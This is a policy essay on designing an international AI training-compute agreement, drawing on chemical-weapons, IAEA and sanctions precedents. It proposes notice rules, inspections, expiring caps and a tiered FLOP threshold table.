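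The chemical rules suggest a better division. They let laboratories make very small amounts without a declaration but require a state to approve each larger site. Similarly, an AI agreement could let anyone do small runs but require larger ones to be backed by a registered organisation for which a government is responsible.

A stated purpose is a poor test on its own, since anyone can describe a training run as research. It is more useful when combined with a cap, as in the chemical rules, because an inspector can compare the stated purpose with the training data. For example, a model for reading scans should not need a large part of the internet's text.

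The cap on computing matters more than the list of eligible users, because it limits the damage even a dishonest user can do. It should apply to each model and everything that went into it, and to the number of chips. Governments would have to set it well below the level they consider dangerous, since better methods will close part of that gap before anyone can react.

### Notice without consent

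Under a notice rule, a researcher reports a training run in advance and then goes ahead. The inspecting body learns who is training what, and no government can stop the run by failing to respond. This seems the best arrangement for runs somewhat above the size allowed without notice.

The notice period has to suit the work. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, so a 30-day notice period would last about four times as long as the run. Researchers who make many runs could submit a yearly forecast, as states do for Schedule 1 chemicals, and then report only significant changes to it.

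A rule that requires only advance notice can also turn into one that requires permission, as American charities found when the State Department used their advance reports to refuse them a licence without giving reasons. To prevent this, an agreement should list the grounds on which the inspecting body may stop a run, such as a false declaration or a link to a banned model, and require it to give written reasons within a fixed time. Some governments will want broader powers in case they discover an unforeseen danger. A short emergency suspension that ends unless a majority confirms it would address that concern without giving any one government a veto.

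### Records and inspection

The 1974 protocol is the clearest warning for AI. MIRI's draft does not require small runs to be reported or small clusters to be monitored. If a country had thousands of these clusters, the inspecting body would have no direct way to confirm that their owners stayed within the limit. The IAEA was in much the same position before 2005.

Inspecting every user would be impractical. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 verification visits and other field checks at over 1,300 sites, and probably far more universities and companies than that have a few AI servers. The inspecting body could instead visit a random sample and require everyone else to keep training logs and saved copies of their models for several years. Chip makers and cloud companies could report who buys or rents chips, which would help to expose a developer who split a hundred clusters among a hundred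 shell companies.

One advantage of computer records over chemical ones is that a developer can rerun part of a training run from a saved copy and show that it leads to the recorded result. A laboratory that has used up a nerve agent cannot produce it again for the inspector. Rerunning the training can confirm what the developer declared, but it cannot reveal a run on chips that the inspector doesn't know about.

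Records also carry risks for honest users, because training data may contain patients' files and saved models may be worth stealing. Small laboratories could keep the material themselves and show it only during inspections, so that the inspecting body would not collect their models in one place.

### Expiry and deadlines

An expiry date, which the Small Quantities Protocol lacked, forces governments to review an exception. But one government may be able to end the exception by blocking its renewal, as with the Council's two-year limit on the exemption for the 1267 regime. Laboratories and hospitals would find it hard to plan a five-year project around an exception that might end after two years.

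A better solution is to keep the exception but let its numerical cap expire. Governments would review the cap every year, and if they could not agree on a new one, it would fall by a formula agreed in advance. A deadlock would then neither abolish small-scale research nor let the cap become steadily more generous. The formula might be too strict or too loose, so governments would still have reason to negotiate. Waiting for an ordinary treaty amendment would be much worse. The chemical lists were first changed after 22 years, and if methods improved threefold a year for that long, a fixed cap would become 31 billion times as generous. That rate is unlikely to last 22 years, but the cap could become useless much sooner.

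Approval by default after a deadline, as under the Goods Review List for Iraq, is the most direct remedy for holds. For AI, this would suit the lower part of the range between training runs that are freely allowed and those that are banned, but it would be dangerous near the top. A government that approves a water pump by mistake can stop further deliveries, but once someone has copied a trained model, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. A developer might also submit hundreds of applications at once and hope that the inspectors miss one.

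For large runs, the developer should therefore have to wait if the governments don't respond, but only until a deadline. The decision could then move from the governments to an expert panel, which would have its own deadline and have to publish its reasons. A government could still argue against the run, but it could no longer block it without giving reasons. MIRI's draft has no deadline for the American and Chinese inspectors, so adding one would be a substantial improvement even without other changes.

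### Permission, exceptions or both

The case for prior permission is stronger for AI than it was for aid. A mistake may be irreversible, and inspectors can learn far more by examining the code and data before a large run than by looking for the model afterwards. The workload would also be manageable. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute by mid-2025, whereas the UN received over 13,000 applications for central and southern Iraq in about four years.

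The main weakness of a veto is that governments may use it for other ends, as the United States seems to have done with aid to North Korea in 2025. The temptation would be greater with AI, because the applicant might be a commercial or military rival. If Washington and Beijing could each block any hospital's training run, either could hold up the other's applications to gain an advantage in a trade dispute. More detailed application forms would not prevent this.

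Standing exceptions make the most sense for small computing runs, which are mostly harmless and too numerous to review individually. They would also help the agreement survive. Researchers who had to wait months for permission to do ordinary work would have good reason to oppose or ignore it, and inspectors who spent their time on student projects would have less time for serious violations. However, a standing exception lets cheats practise within its limits, and those limits will go out of date sooner than limits on chemicals or uranium.

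All three older systems mix the two methods or add checks to the exception, and an AI agreement probably should too. One possible version, with figures that are only an illustration, would work like this:

| Total training behind a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No notice; the developer keeps records and may receive a random inspection |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Notice in advance; the inspecting body can stop the run only on listed grounds |
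| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Permission in advance, with deadlines and written reasons for a refusal |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless governments authorise the run individually |

The hospital that wanted to use 5 × 10²² FLOP would give notice and begin when the notice period ended, instead of waiting for two governments to approve. A developer who split a run of 10²⁴ FLOP into a hundred parts would gain no legal advantage, because the rules would apply to the total.

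Such a system would be more complicated than a single threshold, and developers would keep their projects just below each limit. It would also do little for safety researchers who need to train a very capable model to study how it might misbehave. Their work would fall into the bottom two rows, where the danger is greatest and a single government might still block it. A standing exception for them would have to allow the kind of model the agreement restricts, so they would probably have to work under close supervision at a few shared facilities.
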